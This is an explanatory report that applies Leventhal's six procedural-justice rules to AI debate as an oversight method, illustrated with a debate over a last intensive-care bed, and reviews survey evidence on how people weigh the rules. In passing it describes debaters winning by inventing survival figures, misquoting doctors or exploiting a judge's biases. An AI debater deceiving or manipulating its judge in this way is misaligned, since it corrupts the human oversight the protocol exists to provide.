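# Leventhal's rules for fair procedures applied to AI debate

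## What are Leventhal's six rules, and what would they mean for an AI debate?

Procedural justice is the fairness of how someone makes a decision, as distinct from the fairness of the decision itself. If a teacher marks essays without reading them, a student who happens to get the mark she deserved still has reason to complain. Psychologists began to study such complaints in the 1970s. In 1980, the psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed six rules by which he thought people judge whether a procedure is fair: consistency, bias suppression, accuracy, correctability, representativeness and ethicality.

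In AI debate, two AI systems, the debaters, argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, picks a winner. Computer scientists proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems whose work they cannot check directly. They were concerned more with truth than with fairness. But the judge hears two sides and reaches a verdict, much as a grievance committee does, so Leventhal's rules for fair procedures can be applied to debate too.

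### How psychologists got from outcomes to procedures

Through the 1960s most research on fairness at work followed equity theory, above all in the version of the psychologist J. Stacy Adams. On this theory a worker compares what she gets out of a job with what she puts into it, and then compares that ratio with somebody else's. Pay is fair when

outcomes(A) / inputs(A) = outcomes(B) / inputs(B).

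Equity theory predicts that underpaid workers will feel angry and overpaid workers guilty, and that both will change their behaviour to put things right. *A Taxonomy of Organizational Justice Theories* (Greenberg, 1987) describes the usual experiment. The experimenter hired people for a dull task, often proofreading, and led some of them to believe that their pay was too high or too low, for instance by telling them that an error had given them the same wage as better qualified colleagues. The experimenter then measured how much work they did and how well they did it. The results generally supported the theory.

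These experiments did not examine how the pay had been decided. Leventhal (1980), in *What Should Be Done with Equity Theory?*, observed that every group, from the smallest to a whole society, has to allocate rewards, punishments and resources. He thought equity theory was too narrow in two ways. It treated contribution as the only standard of fair division, though people sometimes think it fairer to share equally or to give most to whoever needs most. It also covered only the final distribution, not the procedure that produced it.

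In the same year Leventhal, with Jurgis Karuza and William Fry, published a companion account called allocation preference theory. It holds that people prefer a procedure to the extent that they expect it to help them reach their goals, one of which is justice. Greenberg lists eight kinds of procedure that, according to the theory, may promote justice. Five of them correspond closely to rules on the list of six (consistent rules, accurate information, safeguards against bias, appeals, ethical standards). The other three concern whether people can choose the decision-maker, whether they know who holds the power to decide, and whether they can change the procedure.

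Leventhal's ideas had little evidence behind them in 1980. Bobocel and Gosse, in *Procedural Justice*, a historical review, call most of them speculative, because hardly anyone had yet studied procedures for allocating rewards. Later researchers found support for the rules, but also found that people mention things missing from the list, such as two-way communication with the person who decides.

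### The six rules

The definitions below follow the wording that Bobocel and Gosse take from Leventhal's chapter. They also draw on Tyler's short explanations in *What Is Procedural Justice?*, a 1988 survey of Chicago residents' dealings with the police and courts.

Consistency means applying the procedure the same way across people and over time. A driving examiner breaks this rule if he fails one learner for rolling through a stop sign and passes the next who does the same, or if he is strict in March and lax in June.

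Leventhal's bias suppression rule requires a fair procedure to keep out both personal self-interest and what he called "blind allegiance to narrow preconceptions". The chair of a school prize committee whose nephew is a candidate breaks the rule through self-interest. A manager with no personal stake can still break it if he made up his mind years ago that nobody from a rival firm can be any good. Preconceptions are harder to spot because there is no interest to declare.

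Accuracy requires decisions to rest on as much good information and informed opinion as possible. A landlord breaks this rule by keeping a tenant's deposit for a scratched floor without looking at the photographs from the day the tenant moved in. Tyler defines accuracy slightly differently, as a procedure's ability to produce solutions of objectively high quality, so his version concerns the quality of the result rather than the information behind it.

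Correctability means there are opportunities to modify or reverse a wrong decision. A student who can ask for a second examiner to mark her paper has such an opportunity, and so does a driver who can contest a parking fine with someone who has the power to cancel it.

Representativeness requires the procedure to reflect the concerns of all the subgroups and individuals whom the decision may affect. A council that moves a bus stop after talking only to motorists breaks the rule. The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker, who studied courtroom procedures in the 1970s, had distinguished control over the process (the chance to present evidence) from control over the decision (a say in the verdict). Tyler points out that Leventhal asked for representation "in all phases" without specifying which kind of control he meant. A council that holds a public hearing and then ignores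 it meets the rule if he meant control over the process, but not if he meant control over the decision.

Ethicality, finally, means that the procedure is "compatible with prevailing moral and ethical values accepted by the individual". An employer who reads all his employees' private messages to find a thief treats them all alike and may identify the right person, but most of the staff would still call the method wrong. Because the standard depends on the values "accepted by the individual", two people with different values can judge the same procedure differently, and Leventhal's rule gives no way to choose between them.

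### Parts of a procedure and weights

Leventhal also divided a procedure into seven parts, since a committee can gather information carefully and still choose its members unfairly. The parts are: selecting the agents who decide, setting the ground rules, gathering information, the structure of the decision, appeals, safeguards against abuse, and mechanisms for changing the procedure. Each of the six rules can apply to each part, which gives 42 questions one could ask about any procedure, though many of them won't matter in a given case.

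He did not think that people give all six rules the same importance. Each rule has a weight, which is how much it counts when a person decides whether a procedure was fair, and the weights shift with the setting. A simple way to write this down is a weighted sum,

F = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₆s₆,

where F is how fair the procedure seems to someone, each s is how well it meets one rule on a scale from 0 to 1, and the weights w add up to 1. Take a housing office that treats every applicant identically and listens to none of them. Suppose it scores 1 on consistency, 0 on representativeness and 0.5 on everything else. An auditor who puts half his weight on consistency and a tenth on each other rule arrives at 0.7. An applicant who puts half her weight on representativeness, and a tenth on each other rule, arrives at 0.3. (The numbers are made up; Tyler's survey and others like it tried to find out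 what the real weights are.) They agree on every fact about the office.

One weakness of the sum is that it lets a high score on one rule make up for a zero on another, and people don't always reason that way. Someone who thinks that lying to an applicant ruins a procedure outright won't change her mind just because the office lied to every applicant consistently.

### A basic AI debate, step by step

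Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the basic protocol as a game with five steps:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. (The two answers may turn out to be the same.)
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides which debater won.
5. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's win is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

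The judge needs an instruction, and Irving and colleagues give the example "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." They illustrate the debate with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would pick Bob. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater no longer believes another statement could change the judge's mind.

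A complete case for Bali or Alaska would cover every argument and every reply to it, forming a tree far too big to show anyone. A debate follows one path through the tree. If both debaters are strong, the path is evidence about the whole tree, because a debater with a better reply somewhere would have used it. This depends on it being harder to lie in a debate than to refute a lie, a claim that Irving and colleagues put at the centre of their proposal and describe as an empirical matter. Later designs try to make this more likely to hold. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which a debater can cross-examine a copy of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate and use tools to look inside the opponent for signs of bad reasoning.

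The fairness of a debate depends a good deal on which of two quite different things happens to the verdict afterwards.

The verdict can serve as advice for someone who reads a debate to learn about a question. In the experiments of *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges gave probabilities instead of just naming a winner, so a judge who had learned little from a confusing debate could report low confidence.

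The verdict can also serve as a training reward. One model debates a copy of itself many times, and each win or loss adjusts the model. This is the use Irving and colleagues mainly had in mind. After training, the model can stop after step 2 and give its answer without a debate. Because human time is expensive, they also suggest training a second model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates. A person who later asks the trained model a question gets an answer shaped by thousands of debates, none of them about her case and most of them without a human judge.

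### The last intensive-care bed

This report uses one example from here on. A hospital has one intensive-care bed left and two patients who need it. The second patient arrived three hours after the first, but the doctors think she is more likely to survive if she gets the bed. Who should get it?

Part of this is factual, since doctors can estimate each patient's chances, well or badly. The rest is a value question, which is about what ought to be done and has no agreed correct answer. Two doctors with identical estimates can still disagree about whether a patient with a better chance should go ahead of one who arrived earlier.

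In a debate on it, one debater argues for the patient who came first and the other for the patient more likely to survive. The second might open by saying that the bed should go where it will save a life. The first replies that survival estimates tend to be lower for people who were already poor or disabled, so giving the bed to the patient with the best chance disadvantages them a second time. The second answers that arrival times are no fairer, because they favour people who live near the hospital or own a car, and the judge then decides.

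Each of Leventhal's parts of a procedure has a counterpart in an AI debate. Selecting agents means choosing the judge and the models that debate. The ground rules are the question, the two permitted answers, the number of rounds and the judge's instruction. The debaters' statements are the information-gathering step, and the decision structure is either one judge or a panel of judges who vote or confer. An appeal could be a second debate before a different judge. Safeguards include any check on false statements, and the mechanism of change is any way for people to revise the protocol.

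*Aircraft Noise Distribution as a Fairness Dilemma* turns the six rules into practical tests for disputes between airports and their neighbours. The tests require an open hearing before a runway is built, payment for noise insulation on the same terms for every resident, and decisions that do not rest on the airport's economic self-interest alone. The table applies the rules to the bed in the same way.

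| Rule | The debate passes if | It fails if, for example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | the verdict stays the same when the debaters exchange sides, or when the judge reads the same speeches in reverse order | "likelier to survive" wins only because its debater spoke last |
| Bias suppression | neither the judge nor anyone who picked the judge gains from either answer, and the judge had not settled the matter beforehand | the judge is a manager whose budget depends on the unit's survival figures |
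| Accuracy | the debaters' claims about the patients are true, and the judge has some means of checking them | a debater invents a survival rate and the judge cannot see the medical notes |
| Correctability | someone with the power to change the verdict can look at it again while that still matters | the verdict goes straight into training and nobody keeps the transcript |
| Representativeness | the concerns of both patients, their families, the staff and future patients reach the judge | neither debater raises what the rule would do to disabled patients |
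| Ethicality | the debaters win by means that the people concerned find morally acceptable | the winner misquotes a doctor or plays on the judge's fear of blame |

Some of these tests are easier to run than others. Anyone with access to the models can swap the debaters' sides and count how often the verdict changes. People have to read the transcript to decide whether the concerns of future patients reached the judge, and they may disagree. The accuracy test covers only the factual half of the question, and no test in the table checks whether the answer is right.

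### Seen as fair and actually fair

The tests in the table depart from Leventhal, who studied perceptions of fairness. *The Effects of Organizational Justice on Positive Organizational Behavior*, a survey and experiment on workplaces, gives his definition of procedural justice as an individual's perception of how fair the elements of a procedure are. Most later research has kept this focus on perception. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) state in a footnote to *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions* that they study perceptions of justice and not any objective definition of it.

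Greenberg illustrates the gap with a study in which two researchers found in company archives that women did better than men in grievance cases, and called this a difference in justice. Greenberg objected that the archives recorded only outcomes. Nobody had asked the men whether they felt unfairly treated, and perhaps they did not.

A debate can seem fair when it isn't, and it can seem unfair even when it passes every test in the table. Suppose the judge in the bed debate tends to side with whoever speaks last. Both families read the transcript, find it courteous and balanced, and accept the verdict. But the procedure was unfair, because the same speeches in the other order would have sent the bed to the other patient. Now suppose the debate passes every test, but one family is appalled that two machines argued about their father and considers the procedure unfair. By the ethicality rule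 as Leventhal wrote it, they are not wrong, because the rule refers to the values that the individual accepts.

Lawyers have long worked with a standard that does not wait for anybody's feelings. *Ethical Review of Animal Research and the Standards of Procedural Justice* summarises the traditional doctrine of natural justice as two requirements, an impartial decision-maker and a fair hearing for everyone with a legitimate interest in the result. An official with a personal stake in a case has to withdraw even if both parties like and trust him. (The doctrine does make some room for appearances: an official must also step aside where outside observers would have reason to doubt his impartiality.)

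We can use the six rules to predict what people will accept, and test those predictions by asking them. We can also use the rules as standards to check against the record of the debate. This second use goes further than Leventhal did. It works worst for ethicality, but it needs little defence for bias, inconsistency and false information, which are faults in a procedure whether or not anybody notices them.

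### Debaters, judges and affected people

In a lawsuit, the people who argue, themselves or through lawyers, are also the people who win or lose. AI debate separates these roles, so it is less clear to whom an unfair debate is unfair.

One reason to treat the debaters equally is to protect whoever relies on the verdict. If one debater gets more words, or the last word, the verdict partly reflects that advantage, and we learn less from it about the question being debated. This reason doesn't depend on what the debaters deserve. Whether we might also owe a debater something for its own sake is a separate and much more speculative matter.

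Debates usually treat judges as instruments, but judges, at least human ones, also have a claim to fair treatment. A judge who decides about the bed based on invented figures has been wronged, and may have to live with the result. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* lets judges report low confidence. This is usually presented as a way to get better information from judges, but it is also considerate to those who would otherwise have to choose a winner without knowing enough.

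The affected people, such as the two patients, their families and future patients, have a stake in the verdict but usually take no part in the debate. Most research on procedural justice is about people in their position, and two findings apply to them.

In Thibaut and Walker's courtroom simulations, as Bobocel and Gosse recount, disputants thought the American adversary system fairer than the inquisitorial system of continental Europe. A third party gives the verdict in both, but the adversary system lets the disputants control how their case is presented. This result doesn't show that people will find AI debate fair, even though it is also adversarial. The disputants valued their own control over the evidence, and in an AI debate the debaters have that control. The people affected by the decision, such as patients, are like litigants who neither chose nor briefed their lawyers. For them,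 the debate may be closer to an inquiry in which they have no say.

Brockner and Wiesenfeld reviewed 45 independent samples, mostly from workplaces and legal settings, and found that the fairness of a procedure affected people's reactions more when the outcome was bad for them. If this also holds for hospitals and machines, which none of those studies tested, fair procedures would matter most to patients who are denied a bed.

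### The objection that debate aims at truth

Someone who builds AI debates could fairly reply that all of this misses the point. A debater loses nothing when the judge decides against it, so there are no parties to satisfy, and the purpose of the debate is to find the right answer. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), a formal model of the debate game, is built on this view. It measures a debate's error by how far the outcome deviates from the true answer, and it treats the judge as fixing the parameters of the game, not as a player in it. The model does not include satisfaction, and it is hard to see why it should. If the question is whether a bridge will hold, a debate that gets the answer right is better than one that gets it wrong, even if everyone is happier with the second.

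The objection seems correct for questions with known correct answers. For these, fair treatment is worth having to the extent that it makes verdicts more accurate, which experiments can measure by scoring the verdicts against the answers. Leventhal would probably have accepted this, since he, like Thibaut and Walker, assumed that people care about fair procedures because such procedures are more likely to lead to fair outcomes.

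The bed is different, and the mathematics in Irving and colleagues helps to show why. They model the judge as a function H that reads a debate and returns 1 if the first debater wins and 0 if the second does. In a debate of two moves on a question q, Alice makes a statement x and Bob replies with y. Alice can win exactly when

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, when she has some statement to which Bob has no reply that would turn the judge. Longer debates add further moves in the same pattern. Their theorem is that for any problem in a very large class (PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes) one can choose a judge H so that perfect play gives the correct answer. The order matters here. First there is a problem with a correct answer, and then one picks a judge that suits it.

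Nobody can take the first step in the case of the bed, because there is no agreed answer to fit H to. The formula therefore describes only what a particular judge could be persuaded to accept and not be talked out of. A judge who cares mostly about equal treatment and a judge who cares mostly about lives saved may hear perfect debaters and still reach opposite verdicts. Some philosophers hold that there is still a true answer, but even if they are right, nobody can check the verdict against it.

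People outside the debate can examine its procedure. They can ask who chose the judge, whether the judge stood to gain, whether the facts about the patients were true, whether the verdict would have changed if the speeches had come in the other order, and whether the losing family could have the verdict reviewed. These questions come from Leventhal's rules, and on a value question they cover most of what outsiders can use to judge the debate.

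Health services reached a similar position years ago, because they have to ration care among people who disagree about how to do it. *Exploring the ethics of global health research priority-setting* explains that a framework called accountability for reasonableness rests on the idea that, when people don't agree on how values should guide such choices, procedures are essential to secure the choices' fairness and legitimacy. *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions*, which used the framework to study a Ugandan hospital, gives its four conditions. Decisions must rest on reasons that fair-minded people can agree are relevant. The decisions and the reasons must be public. There must be a way to challenge and revise decisions, and someone must enforce the other three conditions. The third condition matches Leventhal's correctability rule. None of his six rules requires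 publicity, which is a gap when the procedure is a debate that took place inside a company's training run.

Critics of the hospital framework have already found a limit to this reply. *The ethical canary* notes that people reasonably disagree about procedural principles too, and that a procedure does not remove moral questions, because somebody has to decide which reasons are relevant. The ground rules of a debate raise the same difficulty. The judge is supposed to reward the most useful true statement, but what counts as useful depends on what one is trying to achieve with the bed. If the hospital forbids the debaters to mention the patients' ages, it has answered part of the question before the debate starts. The six rules let the families ask who made that choice and whether anyone consulted them, but they don't settle whether age should count.

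## Which of the six rules matter most to people?

In 1980 Leventhal had no figures for how much weight people give each of his six rules. Some researchers have since asked people which rules matter. Others have asked people how a real procedure treated them, then checked which answers correlate with calling it fair. The two methods give very different results for consistency. It usually comes at or near the top when people name or rank the rules, but it came last in a large survey of people's own dealings with the police and courts.

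### The early studies put consistency first

Tyler lists four early studies of how much the rules matter to people subject to a decision: Fry and Leventhal (1979), Fry and Chaney (1981), Barrett-Howard and Tyler (1986) and Greenberg (1986). All four found that consistency was the main standard, but the evidence was weaker than this agreement suggests. William Fry, Leventhal's co-author on allocation preference theory, co-wrote two of the studies, both of them conference papers. Greenberg studied pay and performance evaluations, where colleagues can easily compare how they were treated.

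Barrett-Howard and Tyler separated consistency across people from consistency over time, and found that people relied mainly on consistency across people. So people should be more annoyed if the driving examiner treats two learners differently than if the examiner becomes more lenient between March and June. Barrett-Howard and Tyler also varied the situation along four dimensions of how people relate to one another. In formal settings, respondents put more emphasis on bias suppression, accuracy, consistency and representativeness. In cooperative settings, they cared more about consistency, accuracy and ethicality. This was early support for Leventhal's view that the weight people give each rule changes with the situation, although consistency mattered in both settings.

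Sheppard and Lewicki (1987) tried a more open method. They asked managers and management students to recall times when a supervisor had treated them fairly or unfairly, and to state the principle behind that judgment. Consistency, representativeness and accuracy stood out. Tyler objected that this method doesn't directly measure how important each rule is. A principle that comes easily to mind may also not be the one that most influenced the judgment.

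### Tyler's survey of Chicago residents

In the spring of 1984, interviewers telephoned a random sample of Chicago residents and interviewed 1,575 people, 63% of those they contacted. Of these, 733 had dealt with the police or courts in the previous year. Tyler left out 81 whose contact had been too slight, such as people who had reported something suspicious and never learned the outcome. Of the remaining 652, 47% had called the police for help, the police had stopped another 31%, and 23% had been to court.

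The interviewers asked about eight features of the experience. Tyler split bias suppression into three measures (bias, honesty and effort to be fair). He merged the chance to state one's case with influence over the decision, because people who reported one tended to report the other. The interviewers also asked how fair the procedures were and how fairly the authorities had treated the person.

| Feature | What the interviewers asked | Correlation with fairness | Weight, everyone | Weight, courts | Weight, police |
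| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effort to be fair | how hard the police or judge tried to be fair | .71 | .30 | .26 | .31 |
| Honesty | whether officials lied or did anything improper | .59 | .23 | .21 | .20 |
| Ethicality | whether they were polite and showed concern for the person's rights | .69 | .21 | .20 | .20 |
| Representation | how much chance the person had to present the case, and how much influence on the decision | .62 | .17 | .15 | .19 |
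| Decision quality | whether officials got the information they needed and tried to bring the problem into the open | .37 | .17 | .26 | .14 |
| Correctability | whether the person knew of an agency that would take a complaint | .04 | .14 | .25 | .10 |
| Bias | whether race, sex, age or the like affected the treatment, or officials favoured one party | .43 | .07 | .13 | .02 |
| Consistency | how the treatment and outcome compared with the past, with expectations and with other people's | .32 | .04 | .04 | .05 |

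The correlation shows how closely each answer went with the fairness judgment on its own. The weight is a standardised regression coefficient. If two people differ by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely the answers spread) on honesty but give the same answers on the other seven features, their fairness ratings will differ by .23 standard deviations on average. The eight features together accounted for 69% of the variation in fairness ratings. The weight for consistency was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

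The top item is whether a police officer tried hard to be fair. Asking that is close to asking whether he was fair, so it is not surprising that the two answers go together. Tyler thinks people try to work out an official's motives, because an official who means well can be trusted next time too. Both explanations could be true. Effort is not on Leventhal's list, and Tyler's ethicality is much narrower than Leventhal's, since it covers only politeness and respect for rights.

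Tyler also asked people whether the police or courts were fair in general, not just in their own case. Effort (.27), ethicality (.15), representation (.12) and honesty (.11) again had the most weight, and the other four features had almost none. The eight features explained only 26% of the variation this time, which makes sense because one encounter is only part of what people know about the police.

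Decision quality, bias and correctability mattered more to people who had been to court than to people who had dealt with the police. Ethicality mattered equally to both groups, though Tyler had expected it to matter more in court. The weights differed more between disputes, which were only 18% of the cases, and all other cases. In disputes, the weight on representation rose to nearly .4, the largest of all, and the weight on effort fell from .30 to .07. The weight on consistency was .12 in disputes and .03 elsewhere, but that difference could have been due to chance.

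People with a bad outcome put more weight on consistency and on the authorities' effort to be fair, while people with a good outcome put more weight on ethicality. If this holds for the last intensive-care bed, the family of the patient who doesn't get it will be more likely than the other family to ask whether the hospital decided earlier cases the same way.

The weights varied much less with the kind of person than with the situation. Tyler found 16 significant differences in 48 comparisons between situations. In 64 comparisons between kinds of people, by sex, age, race, education, income, politics and prior views of the authorities, he found five, about as many as chance would produce. He concluded that Americans largely agree on what a fair procedure is in a given situation, and that probably no procedure is fair in every situation.

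### The figure for correctability doesn't add up

Correctability has a weight of .14 in the table but a simple correlation with fairness of only .04. A feature can have a larger weight than correlation, but only under particular conditions, and these can be checked. In a standardised regression, the correlation between feature k and the fairness rating is

r(k) = w(k) + Σ w(j) · r(j, k), summing over every other feature j,

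where w is a weight and r(j, k) is the correlation between two features. For correctability to have a weight of .14 and a correlation of .04, it would have to go along with *low* scores on the other features, so that the sum came out negative. It doesn't. Its correlations with the others run from .02 to .10, all positive, and the sum adds about .08. The correlation with fairness should therefore be about .22. Working backwards from the printed .04 gives a weight of about −.04.

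The two figures can't both describe the same 652 people. A simple misprint of the .14 is unlikely, because the separate weights for courts (.25) and police (.10) average out to almost exactly that. The correlations may be wrong, or they may come from a different subset of respondents. Tyler doesn't comment on the discrepancy. The true weight could be anywhere from about zero to .14.

The question was also a poor measure of the correctability rule. Whether someone knows of an agency that handles complaints (33% did) depends mostly on that person, not on how the officer or judge behaved. A driver may know of a complaints board that has never overturned a decision, and a clerk may correct a mistake on the spot for someone who has never heard of the board. Tyler's survey therefore isn't good evidence of how much people care about appeals.

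### Why consistency fell from first place to last

Part of the explanation is that a regression weight depends on how much a feature varied in the sample. A survey of restaurant customers would probably find that clean cutlery hardly predicts how much people liked the meal, because nearly all the cutlery was clean. Only 11% of the Chicago respondents reported bias of any kind, which may be one reason its weight is so small. But when researchers ask people directly how important a rule is, people can imagine it being broken.

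Tyler's preferred explanation is that people lacked the information to judge consistency. It is hard to compare a visit about noisy neighbours with a speeding ticket, and only a third of his respondents knew of any recent experience a friend, relative or neighbour had had with the police or courts. In contrast, he points out, prisoners interviewed by the political scientist Jonathan Casper knew a good deal about typical sentences and judged their own against them.

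A third possibility concerns the scoring. Tyler asked people whether they were treated better than, worse than or similarly to others, and 22% said better. Under Leventhal's rule, special favours breach consistency as much as special harshness does. But Tyler used the same answers elsewhere in the paper to measure how favourable the treatment was, and he admits in a footnote that this is a conceptual problem. He doesn't say how he scored them. If the scale ran from worse to better, the people who got special favours scored highest on "consistency", and we can learn little about Leventhal's rule from the coefficient.

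*How do people react to negative procedures?* (van Prooijen, van den Bos and colleagues, 2006) supports the point about information with an experiment in which people could see how someone else fared. The experimenter refused some participants the chance to give an opinion. Participants reacted worst when the experimenter gave that chance to somebody else and the groups involved gave them reason to suspect bias. The experiment combines three rules, since the participant gets no say, another person does, and the person in charge may be prejudiced. That makes it hard to attribute the anger to any one rule, but the result suggests that people weigh inconsistency heavily once they can see it.

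### Nursing homes and health care

Much of the later workplace research doesn't show how much weight people give each rule. Bobocel and Gosse list studies that connect procedural justice with job performance, turnover, theft and sabotage, but a link between unfairness in general and theft doesn't show which rule the employees who stole thought their employer had broken.

Makkai and Braithwaite (1996), in *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance*, measured the rules separately. They studied Australian nursing homes after the federal government took over inspecting them in 1987. Inspectors rated each home on 31 standards in areas such as health care, privacy and safety, and returned to 341 of the homes, mostly 18 to 20 months later. Directors of nursing who were in the job for both visits filled in a questionnaire about how the inspectors had treated them.

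The directors' satisfaction with the inspection programme correlated with ethicality at .46, with control (the study's name for representation) and correctability both at .44, with consistency at .38 and with impartiality at .27. Satisfaction correlated much less with the ratings the home had received, at .01 for the first inspection and .15 for the second. These are simple correlations with satisfaction, not weights in a judgment of fairness, so the order of the rules can't be compared directly with the Chicago order.

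Accuracy came out at only .08, probably because of how Makkai and Braithwaite measured it. They counted how many of the 31 ratings each director agreed with, and the average was 28.5. With so little disagreement, the measure had little variation that could be related to satisfaction. They too suspect the result is an artefact.

Correctability correlated strongly with satisfaction, yet directors hardly ever appealed, and nearly half of them neither agreed nor disagreed with the two questions about it. Makkai and Braithwaite think most had never given it much thought. A New Jersey inspector told them that homes seldom appeal against a ban on new admissions because the ban ends as soon as the home fixes the problem. People who can fix the problem themselves have less need of someone else to reverse the decision, but the losing family in the bed debate can't do that.

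The researchers also looked at whether perceived fairness changed what the homes did. Homes' ratings tended to improve between the visits when their directors felt they had some control over the process. Neither the other rules nor the combined fairness score predicted improvement. Independent inspectors who rated the same homes agreed almost perfectly (.93 to .96), which makes it less likely that these directors simply talked the inspectors into better ratings.

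*Procedural justice in public health care resource allocation* (2005) reports a survey of about 80 members of the British public, who ranked accuracy first, then consistency, impartiality, reversibility (Leventhal's correctability) and transparency. The rank of voice, the feature closest to representativeness, changed with the question format. This is a serious problem for any single list of weights, because voice had the most weight in Tyler's disputes and was the only feature that predicted improvement in the nursing homes.

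In *It ain't what you do, it's the way that you do it*, Dolan, Edlin and colleagues (2007) compared six characteristics of procedures for rationing health care and examined whether people value each for its consequences or for its own sake. Between a quarter and a third of the British respondents valued a given characteristic purely for its own sake.

Wailoo and Anand (2005), in *The nature of procedural preferences for health-care rationing decisions*, found that the importance of each characteristic depended on whether an individual doctor, a health authority or the government was deciding. They also sorted respondents into clusters they labelled proceduralists (47%), anti-consequentialists (38%) and pluralists (15%). This is compatible with Tyler's finding that age, race and income don't change the weights, because people of the same age and income can still hold different philosophies.

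### What job seekers chose when an AI system was judging them

The surveys so far concern human officials. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between AI hiring systems. Each person saw eight pairs of imaginary systems and picked the one in each pair they would prefer to be evaluated by. The systems differed on six features, and a computer set each feature at random. This design, called a conjoint experiment, separates the effects of the features much better than a survey can, because randomization stops good features from clustering together as they do in real police stations.

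The table shows how much each feature raised the chance that people would choose a system, averaged over everything else that varied. It also matches each feature with the closest of Leventhal's rules.

| Feature | Effect, in percentage points | Nearest rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A human decides after suggestions from the AI, instead of the AI alone | +28.7 | none; it concerns who decides |
| The AI screens applicants and a human decides among the rest, instead of the AI alone | +25.7 | none; it concerns who decides |
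| Wrongful rejections of qualified applicants fall from 30% to 10% | +28.5 | accuracy, in Tyler's sense of good results |
| A human reviews the case again after a rejection | +15.6 | correctability, closely |
| The applicant can ask for a human from the start | +12.9 | none; allocation preference theory includes choice of decision-maker |
| The applicant gets a meaningful explanation | +12.8 | none; closest to publicity |
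| Someone independent audits the system for bias | +6.8 | bias suppression, loosely |

Some of these matches are poor. The audit checks for differences between groups across many cases, whereas Leventhal was concerned with a decision-maker who has a stake in the outcome or a closed mind. The audit's effect may be small only because it does nothing for the individual applicant. Wang and colleagues class appeal as a form of voice, so some of the 15.6 points may reflect representativeness. No feature in the experiment represented consistency or ethicality, and no system let applicants make their case before the first decision.

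The comparison between accuracy and appeal also depends on the size of the accuracy improvement. Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% easily beat the right to a second review, but cutting them from 20% to 10% was worth about 14 points, slightly less than the review. This doesn't show that people care more about accuracy than correctability, only that they preferred a big improvement in accuracy to a single yes-or-no feature of correctability.

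The most useful result for debate is that people valued an appeal about equally whether the system wrongly rejected 10% or 30% of qualified applicants. The value of the appeal changed by 0.1 points, with a 90% interval from −2.0 to +2.2, and Wang and colleagues had decided in advance to treat a change of less than five points as negligible. If people wanted an appeal because it catches mistakes, they should have valued it more at 30%, where there are three times as many mistakes to catch. The values of the opt-out and the bias audit also held steady. The advantage of a human decider was about 29 points at error rates of 10% and 20% and 24 points at 30%, but this drop disappeared under a different statistical model, so Wang and colleagues put no weight on it.

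This fits the view that people want an appeal partly because having one is a mark of respect, as do the answers of the British respondents who valued procedures for their own sake, but it doesn't prove it. Applicants may have expected a company with a terrible system to run terrible appeals, or taken the existence of an appeal as a sign that the system was better than its stated error rate. Or they may just have seen an available appeal as a good thing without considering how its value depends on the error rate, as most people would in a quick online task. The descriptions didn't include how often appeals succeed.

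The choices were also hypothetical, and the features were free, whereas real appeals take time and effort. Respondents could not refuse both systems. They came from an online panel, so they don't represent all job seekers.

Still, the result is some evidence against an argument that a designer of AI debate might make, that more accurate verdicts remove the need for appeals and the like. The applicants wanted accuracy, but their desire for the right to a second review was about equally strong at every level of accuracy they saw.

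### Do these weights carry over to AI debate?

None of these researchers asked people about debates between AI systems, so applying their findings to them is a guess, and some parts of that guess are more plausible than others.

The Chicago weights transfer worst where they depend on an official's character. People can ask whether a human judge tried hard to be fair, but it is much less clear how they would answer that question about a model that scores thousands of transcripts. Perhaps they would see no motive in the model at all, and perhaps that is part of why the job seekers valued a human decider so much, though Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

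The weights to expect also depend on which human procedure we compare the debate to. A debate over the bed looks like a dispute, and in the disputes Tyler studied, representation had the largest weight. The patients, who don't argue their own case, might care about having a say even more than the Chicagoans did. The decision is also formal, like a court's, which would raise the weights on decision quality, bias and correctability. And if Wailoo and Anand are right that the weights depend on the level of decision-making, a debate that advises one doctor may call for different weights from one that trains a model for a whole health service.

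Consistency is the rule on which a debate could differ most from the police. Tyler's respondents in Chicago couldn't rerun a traffic stop with a different officer to see whether the outcome changed. A family could learn that the verdict had flipped in a side swap (a rerun with the debaters' answers exchanged), and consistency would then probably matter a great deal to them. The laboratory result on people who watched someone else get a say also suggests this, but its participants weren't dealing with a machine.

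Researchers could use the hiring design to test this directly, describing pairs of debate procedures for the bed and asking people which they would rather have decide about their own parent. The descriptions could vary whether the judge is a person or a model, whether the verdict stayed the same when the debaters swapped sides, whether the families could put points to the debaters, whether the debaters could leave out inconvenient facts, and whether a second judge could reverse the verdict. Asking about people's own parents matters because Wang and colleagues cite evidence that people subject to a decision react differently from onlookers.

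In the hiring study, applicants could compare systems that wrongly reject 10% or 30% of qualified people because the experimenters could stipulate who was qualified. Value questions have no such error rate, so the descriptions in a version for AI debate would have to give the nearest substitute, the share of the debaters' factual claims that turn out to be false.

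## Are both sides of an AI debate treated alike?

Leventhal's consistency rule applies most obviously to how a debate treats the two answers. Suppose two AIs debate whether the last intensive-care bed should go to the patient more likely to survive or the one who arrived first. If the hospital gives the first answer the more skilful debater and the last word, the patient who arrived first has a worse chance of getting the bed, for reasons that have nothing to do with her. Designers can control which debater argues for each answer and the speaking order, and they can rerun the debate with either one swapped.

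### Who argues for which answer

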